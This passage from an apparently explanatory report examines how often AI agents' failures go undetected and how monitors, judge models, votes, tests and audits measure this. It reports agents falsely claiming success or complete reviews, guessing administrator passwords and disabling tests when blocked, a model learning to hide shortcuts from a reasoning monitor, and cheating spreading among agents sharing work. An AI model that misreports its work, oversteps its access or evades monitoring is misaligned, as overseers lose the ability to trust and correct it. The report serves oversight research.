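The average penalty is lowest when the agent's stated probability of success, q, equals its true probability, p, so the agent can't lower its penalty by exaggerating. For an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks, the average penalty is 0.20 if it claims 100% every time and 0.16 if it claims 80% every time. The penalty is zero if it gives 100% to every success and 0% to every failure. Discrimination therefore reduces the penalty much more than calibration does. But a model that can't tell its failures from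 its successes will do best by stating 80% on every task, and staff then can't use its reports to pick out likely failures.

### Checking the state of the system

An operator can check what the agent changed instead of relying on the agent's estimate. If the agent claims to have issued a refund, a program can look for the refund in the database. On tau2-bench, false success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the shop tasks, where only the agent could change the system. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the system, the share was 3%. Advani treats this difference as a hint, because the telecom tasks also differed in other ways and were the only set in which the customer could check.

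For high-stakes uses, Advani recommends directly comparing the agent's actions with the state of the system. This works best if someone has specified what the final state should be, as benchmark designers do. Without such a specification, a program can confirm that a refund exists but may not detect that it went to the wrong customer.

### Agents that ask for help

An agent can also stop and ask for help before it makes a false claim. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this with ImpasseBench, a set of software repair tasks with added obstacles. In some tasks, the agent lacked permission to change the file containing the bug, so only a person could unblock it. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced 19,371 runs.

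When a task needed outside help, the agents almost always saw enough evidence to tell, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made about 39 more tool calls, and 34% of the runs continued until they reached the 80-step limit. Some agents guessed administrator passwords or disabled tests, always after the evidence was available. They could have finished honestly by marking the work as unverified.

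Adding a tool for requesting human help cut the share of runs that reached the limit to 6.7%. The share with unsafe requests fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. A small drawback was that GPT-5.6 Terra, a version of GPT-5.6, gave up too early in nine runs where the fault would have cleared after two failed attempts.

A request for help also has to include enough information for a person to continue the work. GPT-5.6 Terra graded the requests without knowing which model wrote each one. Nearly all described the obstacle, but 36% did not fully explain what the agent had already done or checked. Terra asked for help in 94% of its blocked runs, and 92% of its requests were good enough to act on, so about 86% of these runs produced a usable request. Kimi K2.5 asked for help in 82% of its blocked runs, but only 53% of its requests were good enough to act on, so only 43% of these runs produced a usable request.

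The smallest model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, asked for help in just 20% of blocked runs. Chen and colleagues therefore added a rule-based monitor. When it detects a pattern such as a refused edit followed by a refused attempt to change permissions, it reminds the agent to reconsider what it can still do. With the monitor, the agent asked for help in 43% of blocked runs on a separate set of tasks, up from 16%. When a script responded to these requests by removing the obstacle, the share of tasks repaired rose from 8% to 22%. Success on tasks without obstacles hardly changed.

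These obstacles produce error messages, but a wrong repair that runs without errors gives the agent much less reason to stop. The rates for blocked tasks therefore probably overstate d for failures in general.

Asking more often also takes up people's time, as it did for Waymo's remote assistants. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies how several agents should share one person's attention. For instance, an agent can keep looking for the missing information while its question is unanswered, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

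### Newer models

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok-4.6, in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents to review a collection of files, such as the code of a payments service, and checked the tool-call records to see which files each agent had opened. The test was lenient because reading one distinctive line counted as opening the file. All the files fitted within the models' memory limits.

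In 774 of 1,140 runs (68%), the agent left at least one file unopened. It reported this in only 152 (20%) of those runs, claimed a complete review in 53%, and did not mention the gap in the rest. If a person finished every review that an agent reported as incomplete, the share of complete reviews would rise from 32% to 45%.

The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. More capable models in the same family were not reliably more honest about the gaps. Agents opened more files when they were required to delegate parts of the work to other agents, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete had misleading reports, depending on the model.

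Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. However, the researchers designed the five tasks to demand thorough reading, after finding that simpler tasks did not reliably produce false claims. Such claims would probably be less common in routine work.

Training against false claims has not removed them. OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. To reduce such claims, the company began training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but 94% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. Models that learn to admit that a task is impossible may still not admit that they left a possible but tedious task unfinished.

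Results also depend heavily on the test. Digital Applied (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own evaluation, Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In the file reviews, 40 of Fable 5's 53 incomplete runs were misleading. The two Fable 5 figures are compatible because they come from different tasks and the second covers only runs in which the agent left something out. The second is closer to what the reliability formula requires, because d is a rate among failures.

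Instructions from the company that deploys an agent can also affect its honesty. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is more likely than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert things it knows to be false. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Anthropic's newer pair of models on 9 November. The company's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, includes advice on what to do when the model ends its turn before the work is done. An upgrade can change the detection rate, so a developer who switches to the new model has to measure d again on the tasks that model will perform.

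## Using a second model to check an LLM agent

If an agent does not reliably report its own failures, something else has to look for them. People can read only a fraction of what agents produce, so operators often give the job to another language model or to a program. Four set-ups are common:

- A judge is a model that reads the record of the work and decides whether the agent succeeded.
- In a vote, several models answer the same question or judge the same work, and the majority decides.
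- Executable tests run the agent's code and compare the results with the expected ones.
- A reasoning monitor reads what the agent writes while it works through a task, and looks for signs of trouble such as a plan to skip a step.

Each set-up comes with a figure from some trial, and it is tempting to multiply that figure by the agent's failure rate. The table uses invented figures for a case where the agent fails 10% of its tasks and someone corrects every failure the check catches.

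| Check | Figure from a trial | Calculated failure rate | What the calculation assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Right 92% of the time | 0.8% | The judge does as well on the agent's errors as on average |
| Vote among three models | Each is wrong on 10% of tasks | 2.8% | The models' errors are independent |
| Executable tests | Catch 95% of deliberately planted bugs | 0.5% | The agent's own bugs resemble the planted ones |
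| Reasoning monitor | Flags 89% of known shortcuts | 1.1% | The agent keeps writing about its shortcuts as openly as it did in the trial |

One reason to doubt the 0.8% is that Advani's judges were only slightly better than chance at spotting false success. Another is that the judge and the agent may be wrong about the same things.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On Helm, a public leaderboard with 71 models, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked at random from each question's three wrong options. On another leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for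 random errors.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often. But accurate models also matched more often than inaccurate ones, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Using a checker from a different company therefore helps less than one might hope.

This measure supplies only part of the detection rate. For a checker that compares its own answer with the agent's:

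share of errors missed = P(checker wrong | agent wrong) × P(same answer | both wrong)

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If the checker is wrong on half of the agent's errors, a 60% match rate means that it misses 30% of them, compared with 17% if wrong answers were random.

Shared errors also distort a judge's estimate of the base failure rate. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same answer. A developer who uses one model both to estimate p and to catch failures will therefore miss the same errors in both tasks.

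Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so raw agreement makes good models look alike. Their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

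The measure is 0 when two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would, and positive when they agree more. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each option.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Nine models used as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The preference for similar models remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

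These results come from multiple-choice questions and models that are now old. Goel and colleagues also point out that checking a solution can be easier than producing one, so a judge might catch errors it would have made itself.

### From shared errors to fallback coverage

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models as judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each had to pick the better response in 400 pairs with known answers. They chose correctly about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

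This is enough to calculate what one such model is worth as a check on another. If two models have the same error rate p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

P(checker wrong | agent wrong) = p + ρ(1 − p)

share of the agent's errors caught = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)

When a decision has only two options, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so the checker misses every error they share. If an agent and a second model each make the same 10,000 decisions of this kind, and a person correctly settles every disagreement, the only errors left are those that both models made.

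| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's errors | 800 | 800 |
| Errors caught | 736 | 324 |
| Errors missed | 64 | 476 |
| Fallback coverage | 92% | 40% |
| Final failure rate | 0.64% | 4.8% |

The checker is 92% accurate in both columns. A developer who used that figure as the fallback coverage would expect the check to cut failures by a factor of more than 12, but it cuts them by less than half.

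Some of the overlap could come from wrong reference answers, because accurate models would all be marked wrong on those pairs. Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of the labels for a separate group of ten judges, and the correlation barely changed. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels would affect their results less than those of models that are wrong on only 8%.

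A weaker checker shares fewer errors with a strong agent. The six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested averaged 89% accuracy, and the correlation between errors by models from different companies was 0.42. The correlation was only 0.07 between these models and five small open-weight models, which averaged 66% accuracy. At those averages, a second leading model catches about 52% of the first one's errors and a small model catches about 57%, but the small model also flags about 33% of the correct decisions, compared with 6% for the leading model. Tossing a coin would catch 50% of the errors and flag 50% of the correct decisions, so the small model's lower correlation helps much less than it seems to.

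### Votes among models

If the errors of GPT, Claude and Grok were independent, a majority vote among the three would be wrong 1.8% of the time. In Hossain and colleagues' test, it was wrong 6.7% of the time, only slightly less often than the average model. On another set of 300 pairs, about safety, the vote was right 68% of the time and the average model 71%. A vote can do worse than the average model because it discards a correct answer whenever the other two models make the same error.

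A common way to express the loss is the number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation of 0.39 made them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items and its best member on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

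Kohli attributes little of the gap between the panel and an independent one to shared difficulty, whereas Eckhardt and Lee traced joint failures to cases that are hard for everyone. The two findings may be compatible, because Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed, and a question that people find easy may still mislead most models.

An operator might accept unanimous verdicts and send the rest to a person. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of those (9%). If the judges' errors were independent, almost none of these verdicts would have been wrong. Sending the other 681 items to a person would catch about 250 of the panel's 280 errors (90%), but the person would have to check more than two thirds of the work. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so routine work would probably produce fewer split votes.

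Other 2026 studies also found little or no gain from combining models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that got a question wrong usually picked the same wrong option. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points, and letting the models debate did not help. Voting still has an advantage when no labelled answers are available, because the operator doesn't know which model is best and could pick a poor one.

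Even a different kind of model may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a cheaper, faster judging model was confidently wrong. A panel of three LLMs gave the same wrong answer in 82 of them.

*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that average independence is the wrong measure, because one extra check can change the result only when the vote is close. If the aim is to improve accuracy, it therefore makes sense to use extra checks on close votes. But this would not correct the 29 items on which all nine of Kohli's judges agreed on the wrong answer.

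### Training can make errors harder to see

A reasoning monitor can catch only what the agent writes down. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. The model could then lower its penalty by not mentioning a shortcut, even if it still took it. The share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during training, so even a monitor that read the reasoning perfectly could have caught at most 88.8% of the shortcuts at the start and 63.6% at the end.

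Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more detail from the model's safety report. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Signs of shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

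Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% increase. A perfect monitor would have flagged 89 and missed 11 at the start, then flagged 80 and missed 46 at the end. An operator who judged progress by the number of alarms would conclude that shortcuts had fallen by a tenth, when they had risen by a quarter. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

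A model's misleading account of its work can also make a correct alarm look false. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat, and at first mistook several alarms for grader bugs. The model's description of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from its code, and the difference mattered to whether it had cheated. A reviewer who read only the description would have dismissed the alarms.

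*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less on complex tasks. If the report is right, the base failure rate has fallen. But undetected cheating may not have fallen if developers mainly trained away the kinds that raised alarms.

### Agents that see each other's work

Multiplying one agent's failure rate across a team assumes that an agent behaves the same way in a team as it does alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code failed. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, while a cheating agent wrote code to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

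When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Most experiments used GPT-5.6-luna, but all the OpenAI models Vaid tested showed the effect to some degree. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

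At these rates, about one of 16 agents working separately would cheat. If the other 15 then saw that agent's accepted code, about 14 of them would cheat too. An undetected failure in such a team therefore does far more harm than a failure by one agent working alone, and agreement among the agents is not evidence that the work is sound.

Catching a cheat did not fully stop other agents from cheating after they saw it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, a detection rate above 99%. Yet 59 of 172 agents (34%) cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, where it was nearly always labeled "rejected". Displaying the caught cheats raised the base failure rate. Warnings from honest agents helped more. When the record contained an unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

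Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task contained a faulty test, so the figures do not measure how often this happens in ordinary work. The effect also did not always last. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next.

*DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar case from a research project in which Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on. One agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. tbreak reports that the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems by then, and that the remaining 34 were cleared in 27 minutes as the exploit spread through a shared library. About a quarter of the agents audited the false proofs, warned others or filed complaints, but they had no means of stopping the cheating.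 The failures were noticed but not corrected because h, the share of noticed failures that reach a working fallback, was close to zero.

### Counting safeguards as layers

Developers rarely rely on one check. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate headings for training, safeguards that act while the model is in use, and monitoring after launch. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. Neither description commits the company to a combined miss rate, but a safety case that counts several safeguards as separate layers encourages readers to estimate one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) multiplies the layers' miss rates, on the condition that the layers fail independently.

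Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much depends on that condition. Ten layers that each fail with probability 0.1 all fail together with probability 0.0000000001 if they are independent, and with probability 0.1 if they always fail together. To find out which extreme is closer to the truth for alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend, they listed seven conditions that could defeat a method and asked which methods each one threatens. The table gives their answers for five of the seven methods:

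- RLHF trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs.
- RLAIF uses ratings from another AI, based on written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor's labels to train a stronger model.
- In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and alters the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty.

| Could this condition defeat the method? | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
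|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deceptive tendencies emerge early in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
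| The model generalises dangerously from its alignment training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training share almost all their weaknesses, so using all three adds little protection against these conditions. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. The two remaining methods are Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals, and iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs. Both avoid most of the conditions but are costly enough that developers may not use them.

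Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and its entries are judgements, not measurements. A "yes" means only that the method has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition. The table doesn't show how likely the condition is, or whether two methods marked "yes" for it would fail on the same occasion. A developer can use the table to help choose a second method, but not to get a correlation for the formula.

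Few studies have measured real stacks. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a test of seven safeguards on one model, in which all 15 pairs that the researchers could measure tended to fail together. Most of this tendency disappeared when they grouped the cases by difficulty, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict. Difficulty helps explain the shared failures but doesn't make them less frequent, because the stack still has to handle the difficult cases.

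Defenders of layering can reply that layers don't have to be independent to be useful. Suppose that each of Dung and Mai's ten layers still has an overall failure rate of 10%, but that one condition, with a probability of 1%, defeats them all. If they otherwise fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is about 1%. This is 100 million times the result of multiplying the ten failure rates together, but only a tenth of the failure rate of a single layer. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* adds that a layer too weak to stop a threat may still delay it or raise an alarm, which gives other defences time to work.

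In the same example, adding an eleventh layer with the same weakness leaves the risk at 1%, however reliable that layer is otherwise. Adding a layer that fails half the time, whether or not the shared condition holds, cuts the risk to 0.5%. Dung and Mai therefore recommend that research should often favour methods with different weaknesses over more reliable methods with the same ones.

### When tests or proofs make a better checker

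Executable tests are one way to get a check with different weaknesses. A test runs the program and observes the result, whereas a judge that reads the program has to predict what it will do, and may make the same wrong assumption as the agent that wrote it. Tests suit tasks in which someone can state the right result in advance or easily recognise it, such as a calculation that a program can reverse.

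Tests cover only the inputs that someone tried. When Knight and Leveson's experiment was repeated with coding agents, for example, many programs shared a fault that the acceptance tests had missed. A formal proof covers all inputs. The developer writes a specification, which states precisely what the program must do, and a proof checker verifies every step of an argument that the program meets it. The checker is a small conventional program, and it rejects an invalid argument even if the argument sounds plausible.

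Neither method checks whether the specification is right. Suppose a developer asks for a sorting program but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker would correctly accept a proof that it does. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. If the agent writes the specification or the tests, the same misunderstanding of the request can appear in both the program and its check, and the program will pass.

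Vaid's faulty test rejected every correct program and accepted every cheat. The AI reviewer, which could compare the code with the instructions, rejected nearly all the cheats. So a model can be the better checker when the test is wrong, but tests are usually better when the code has a fault that is hard to see by reading.

If 5% of an agent's failures come from misreading what the user wanted, even a perfect proof that the code matches the agent's specification catches at most 95% of its failures. To catch the rest, someone has to compare the specification with the request, and a second model that does so may misread the request in the same way.

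## How the rate of undetected failures is estimated

An undetected failure looks like a success in the records. When a diagnostic model wrongly clears a scan, or an agent reports a refund it never made, the log shows an ordinary completed case. Records of alarms and interventions therefore aren't enough to calculate the detection rate d. Suppose a log of 100,000 cases contains 600 alarms that turned out to be real failures. If the system also missed 6 failures, d is 99%, but if it missed 400, d is 60%, and the log is the same either way. Telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the log, and every method of getting it has its own bias.

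### Random audits of accepted cases

The most direct method is to draw a random sample of the cases that raised no alarm and have people check them thoroughly. The share of failures in the sample estimates the share among all accepted cases. If the sample contains no failures, the true rate r could still be above zero, because the chance that n random audits all come back clean is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n:

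upper bound ≈ 3/n

So 3,000 clean audits support the claim that at most 0.1% of accepted cases are failures, and 300 support only 1%.

The bound of 3/*n* assumes that auditors notice every failure in the cases they review. If they notice only a fraction *a* of the failures, the bound becomes 3/(*a* × *n*). With *a* at 70%, the bound after 3,000 audits that find no failures is about 0.14%. For some kinds of failure, *a* may be close to zero, as when a physician in Utah's pilot judges a renewal using only the information the AI gathered.

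The developer also has to set the number of audits in advance. If the true rate of undetected failures is 0.1%, a batch of 3,000 audits has a 5% chance of finding no failures. A developer who keeps drawing new batches until one finds none has a 40% chance of succeeding within ten tries, even if the system never improves.

A bound on undetected failures gives a lower bound on the detection rate, d, when the rate of detected failures is known. If confirmed alarms show detected failures in 0.9% of all cases, and 3,000 clean audits put undetected failures at no more than 0.1%, then d is at least 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%, which is not enough to support a claim of 99% for this system.

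If there are too many alarms to check them all, auditors can sample both groups. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studies the same problem in legal document searches, where lawyers need to know what share of the relevant documents a search has found. In terms of failures, the estimate is:

d ≈ F₁ / (F₁ + F₀)

F₁ is the number of flagged cases multiplied by the share of failures in the flagged sample, and F₀ is the same for unflagged cases. In one of Webber's examples, a search retrieves 2,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant, and leaves behind 100,000, of which 3,000 are relevant. It has found 25% of the relevant documents. If reviewers check 100 documents from each group, their estimate of that percentage averages 31%. About one time in 20, they find nothing relevant in the sample of documents left behind, and the estimate is 100%. Webber warns that people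 who evaluate their own search have an incentive to check fewer documents, because a small sample is less likely to turn up a miss.

*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors who say a random sample of 385 documents has a margin of error of ±5%. That margin applies to a share of the whole sample. In Webber's example, only about 15 of the 385 documents would be relevant, so the margin on the share of relevant documents found would be about ±22 percentage points.

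### Testing the monitor on known failures

An assessor who has a collection of failures can run the monitor on them and count the alarms. If it detects 45 of 50, the estimated detection rate d is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 78% to 97%. The lower end is the detection rate at which 45 or more detections would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 45 or fewer would. At the lower end, the monitor misses about 22% of failures, more than twice the 10% implied by the estimate.

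Demonstrating a high detection rate requires many failures. The last column of the table assumes that the base system fails in 1% of cases and that people check every case to find the failures.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failures needed if the monitor misses none | Failures needed if it misses one | Cases to check if it misses none |
|---|---|---|---|
| d is at least 90% | 29 | 46 | 2,900 |
| d is at least 95% | 59 | 93 | 5,900 |
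| d is at least 99% | 299 | 473 | 29,900 |

Failures collected from alarms and complaints are mostly ones that somebody noticed, so an estimate of d based on them would be too high, although collecting them would take much less work.

Repeated runs on the same failures add little information about the rate of undetected failures. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had language models review code that describes computer chips. When three of the models judged each item five times, each gave the same verdict all five times on 93–94% of items. Testing 60 failures five times each is therefore closer to running 60 independent tests than 300.

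Labeling errors can also account for much of the measured miss rate when misses are rare. Mahmud found that six of the 120 supposedly faulty designs worked correctly and had failed their tests because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs the models seemed to miss.

### Planting faults

Natural failures are scarce, so engineers often make their own, a method called fault injection. They plant faults in cases that would otherwise go well, run the system, and calculate:

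d ≈ planted faults that raise an alarm in time / all planted faults

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated car receives faulty commands near checkpoints and the edges of restricted zones. An alarm counts only if it comes while the car can still recover.

Planted errors can also reveal a careless check. In one of Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that it had evaluated 210 issue packets, but it had opened only 24 of the 519 files and missed all three planted defects.

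Reviewers can use planted errors to estimate how many natural ones remain. Suppose they find 40 of 50 planted errors and 24 natural ones. If they find 80% of natural errors too, there are 24 / 0.8 = 30 in total, and 6 remain. But if natural errors are harder to notice and the reviewers find only 60% of them, there are 40 in total, and 16 remain.

In Mahmud's results, twelve models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones on the same 42 chip designs. An assessor who relied on the planted bugs would have estimated the detection rate d at 98.2% instead of 94.4% and expected only about a third of the actual undetected failures. A planted bug often changes a single visible symbol, such as a comparison sign. Most of the real bugs came from language models, which had also written plausible code around them.

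Some planted bugs look natural. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 people with Python experience tried to tell real bugs from synthetic ones and were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also found no evidence that experts could reliably tell its planted bugs from natural ones. However, both tests measured how natural the bugs look, and a natural-looking planted bug can still be easier to find than a real one.

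The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because planted faults may be harder to diagnose than real ones. *DataTrace* (2026) compares planted faults in data-processing systems with ten real incidents. The real faults were almost all logic mistakes that caused no error message, while the planted ones were more varied. Yet GPT-5 located the cause of 70% of the real faults and 43% of the planted ones. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, also did better on the real faults, and the third and weakest model did about equally badly on both. Ten incidents are too few to settle which kind is easier, but these results are a reason not to treat a result on planted faults as a safe upper limit on d.

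The way a planted fault is simulated also matters. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares two ways of simulating too much light in the cameras of the Apollo driving software. A general brightness increase led to an average of 9.6 safety violations, compared with 28.1 for a model of an overexposed camera. Before relying on planted faults, an assessor can check whether the monitor detects them at roughly the same rate as the available natural failures.

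### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

If two reviewers search the same cases separately, the overlap between their finds indicates how many failures both of them missed. This method, capture–recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers mark the animals they catch and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ failures, with m in common, then:

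estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose reviewer A finds 40 failures and reviewer B finds 30, with 20 in common. B found half of A's failures, so if B also found half of all failures, the total is 60. The reviewers found 50 different failures, so about 10 remain undetected. With the usual adjustment for small samples, the 95% interval for the total is about 50 to 70, so about 0 to 20 failures could remain. The same counts give estimated detection rates of 67% for A and 50% for B, which an assessor can use as values of *a* in the audit formula.

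*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* applies the method to two patient databases and lists its assumptions, which are that the two sources are independent and that every case has the same chance of appearing in each. The second assumption doesn't hold when reviewers find the same easy failures. Suppose there are 100 failures, 40 of them so subtle that neither reviewer would ever notice them. One reviewer could find 40 of the other 60 and the second could find 30, with 20 in common, and the estimate would be 60 instead of 100. This error is caused by the varying difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee describe, which also causes two channels to fail together.

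*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* compares capture-recapture estimates with the actual number of defects in inspected software documents. The estimates tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because dependence between sources can't be detected with only two.

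When reviewers look for different things, their findings overlap less, which makes the estimated total number of failures too high. *PROBE* (2026) found that coding agents detect different bugs from the ones human maintainers fix, so pairing an agent with a person could have this effect.

### When people check mainly the flagged cases

Patients with a suspicious scan usually have a biopsy, and most patients with a normal scan don't. The known cases of disease therefore come mostly from suspicious scans, which makes the detection rate look too high. Statisticians call this verification bias. Begg and Greenes devised a widely used correction. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) illustrate it with 500 invented patients.

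| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Disease found | Estimated patients with disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. The correction assumes that disease is equally common in patients with the same scan result, whether or not they had a biopsy. This gives 67 detected cases and 50 missed ones, so the corrected detection rate is 57%.

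The calculation has the same form as Webber's, but here doctors and patients choose who gets checked. It is reliable only if nothing besides the scan result influenced that choice. If doctors ordered biopsies after a normal scan mainly for patients with symptoms, those 40 patients were probably sicker than the other 360, and the corrected rate would be too low. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes an extension for cases where the decision to check depends on several tests.

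The precision of the corrected rate depends more on the number of misses found than on the number of patients, so the correction is unstable for a good screening test, which misses few cases. If 2 of the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found disease instead of 5, the corrected rate would be 77%. With 1 it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a cervical cancer study of 435 people that reported a corrected rate of 100% because it found no missed cases. One missed case would have lowered the rate to 70%. In a study of heart scans with 32 known misses, changing that number to 25 or 40 would have moved the rate by only about three percentage points.

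### Outcomes that arrive late

Sometimes the only way to find a missed failure is to wait, as the mammography trials did by counting interval cancers. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Doctors checked 57 of them with a more definitive test and judged the other 74 to be free of clots because they saw no sign of one during follow-up. If a scan missed a clot that then dissolved without causing symptoms, the scan would be counted as correct.

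Early counts are too low because some harmful outcomes become known only months later. NHTSA, for instance, did not receive Tesla's report of a fatal November 2023 crash until June 2024. If 40% of harmful outcomes have become known within six months in the past, then 20 known outcomes at six months imply about 50 in total. This correction works only if the delays stay the same. A simpler approach is to count only cases old enough for nearly all outcomes to be known, but the result may describe an outdated version of the system.

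### When the worst failures are the least likely to be reported

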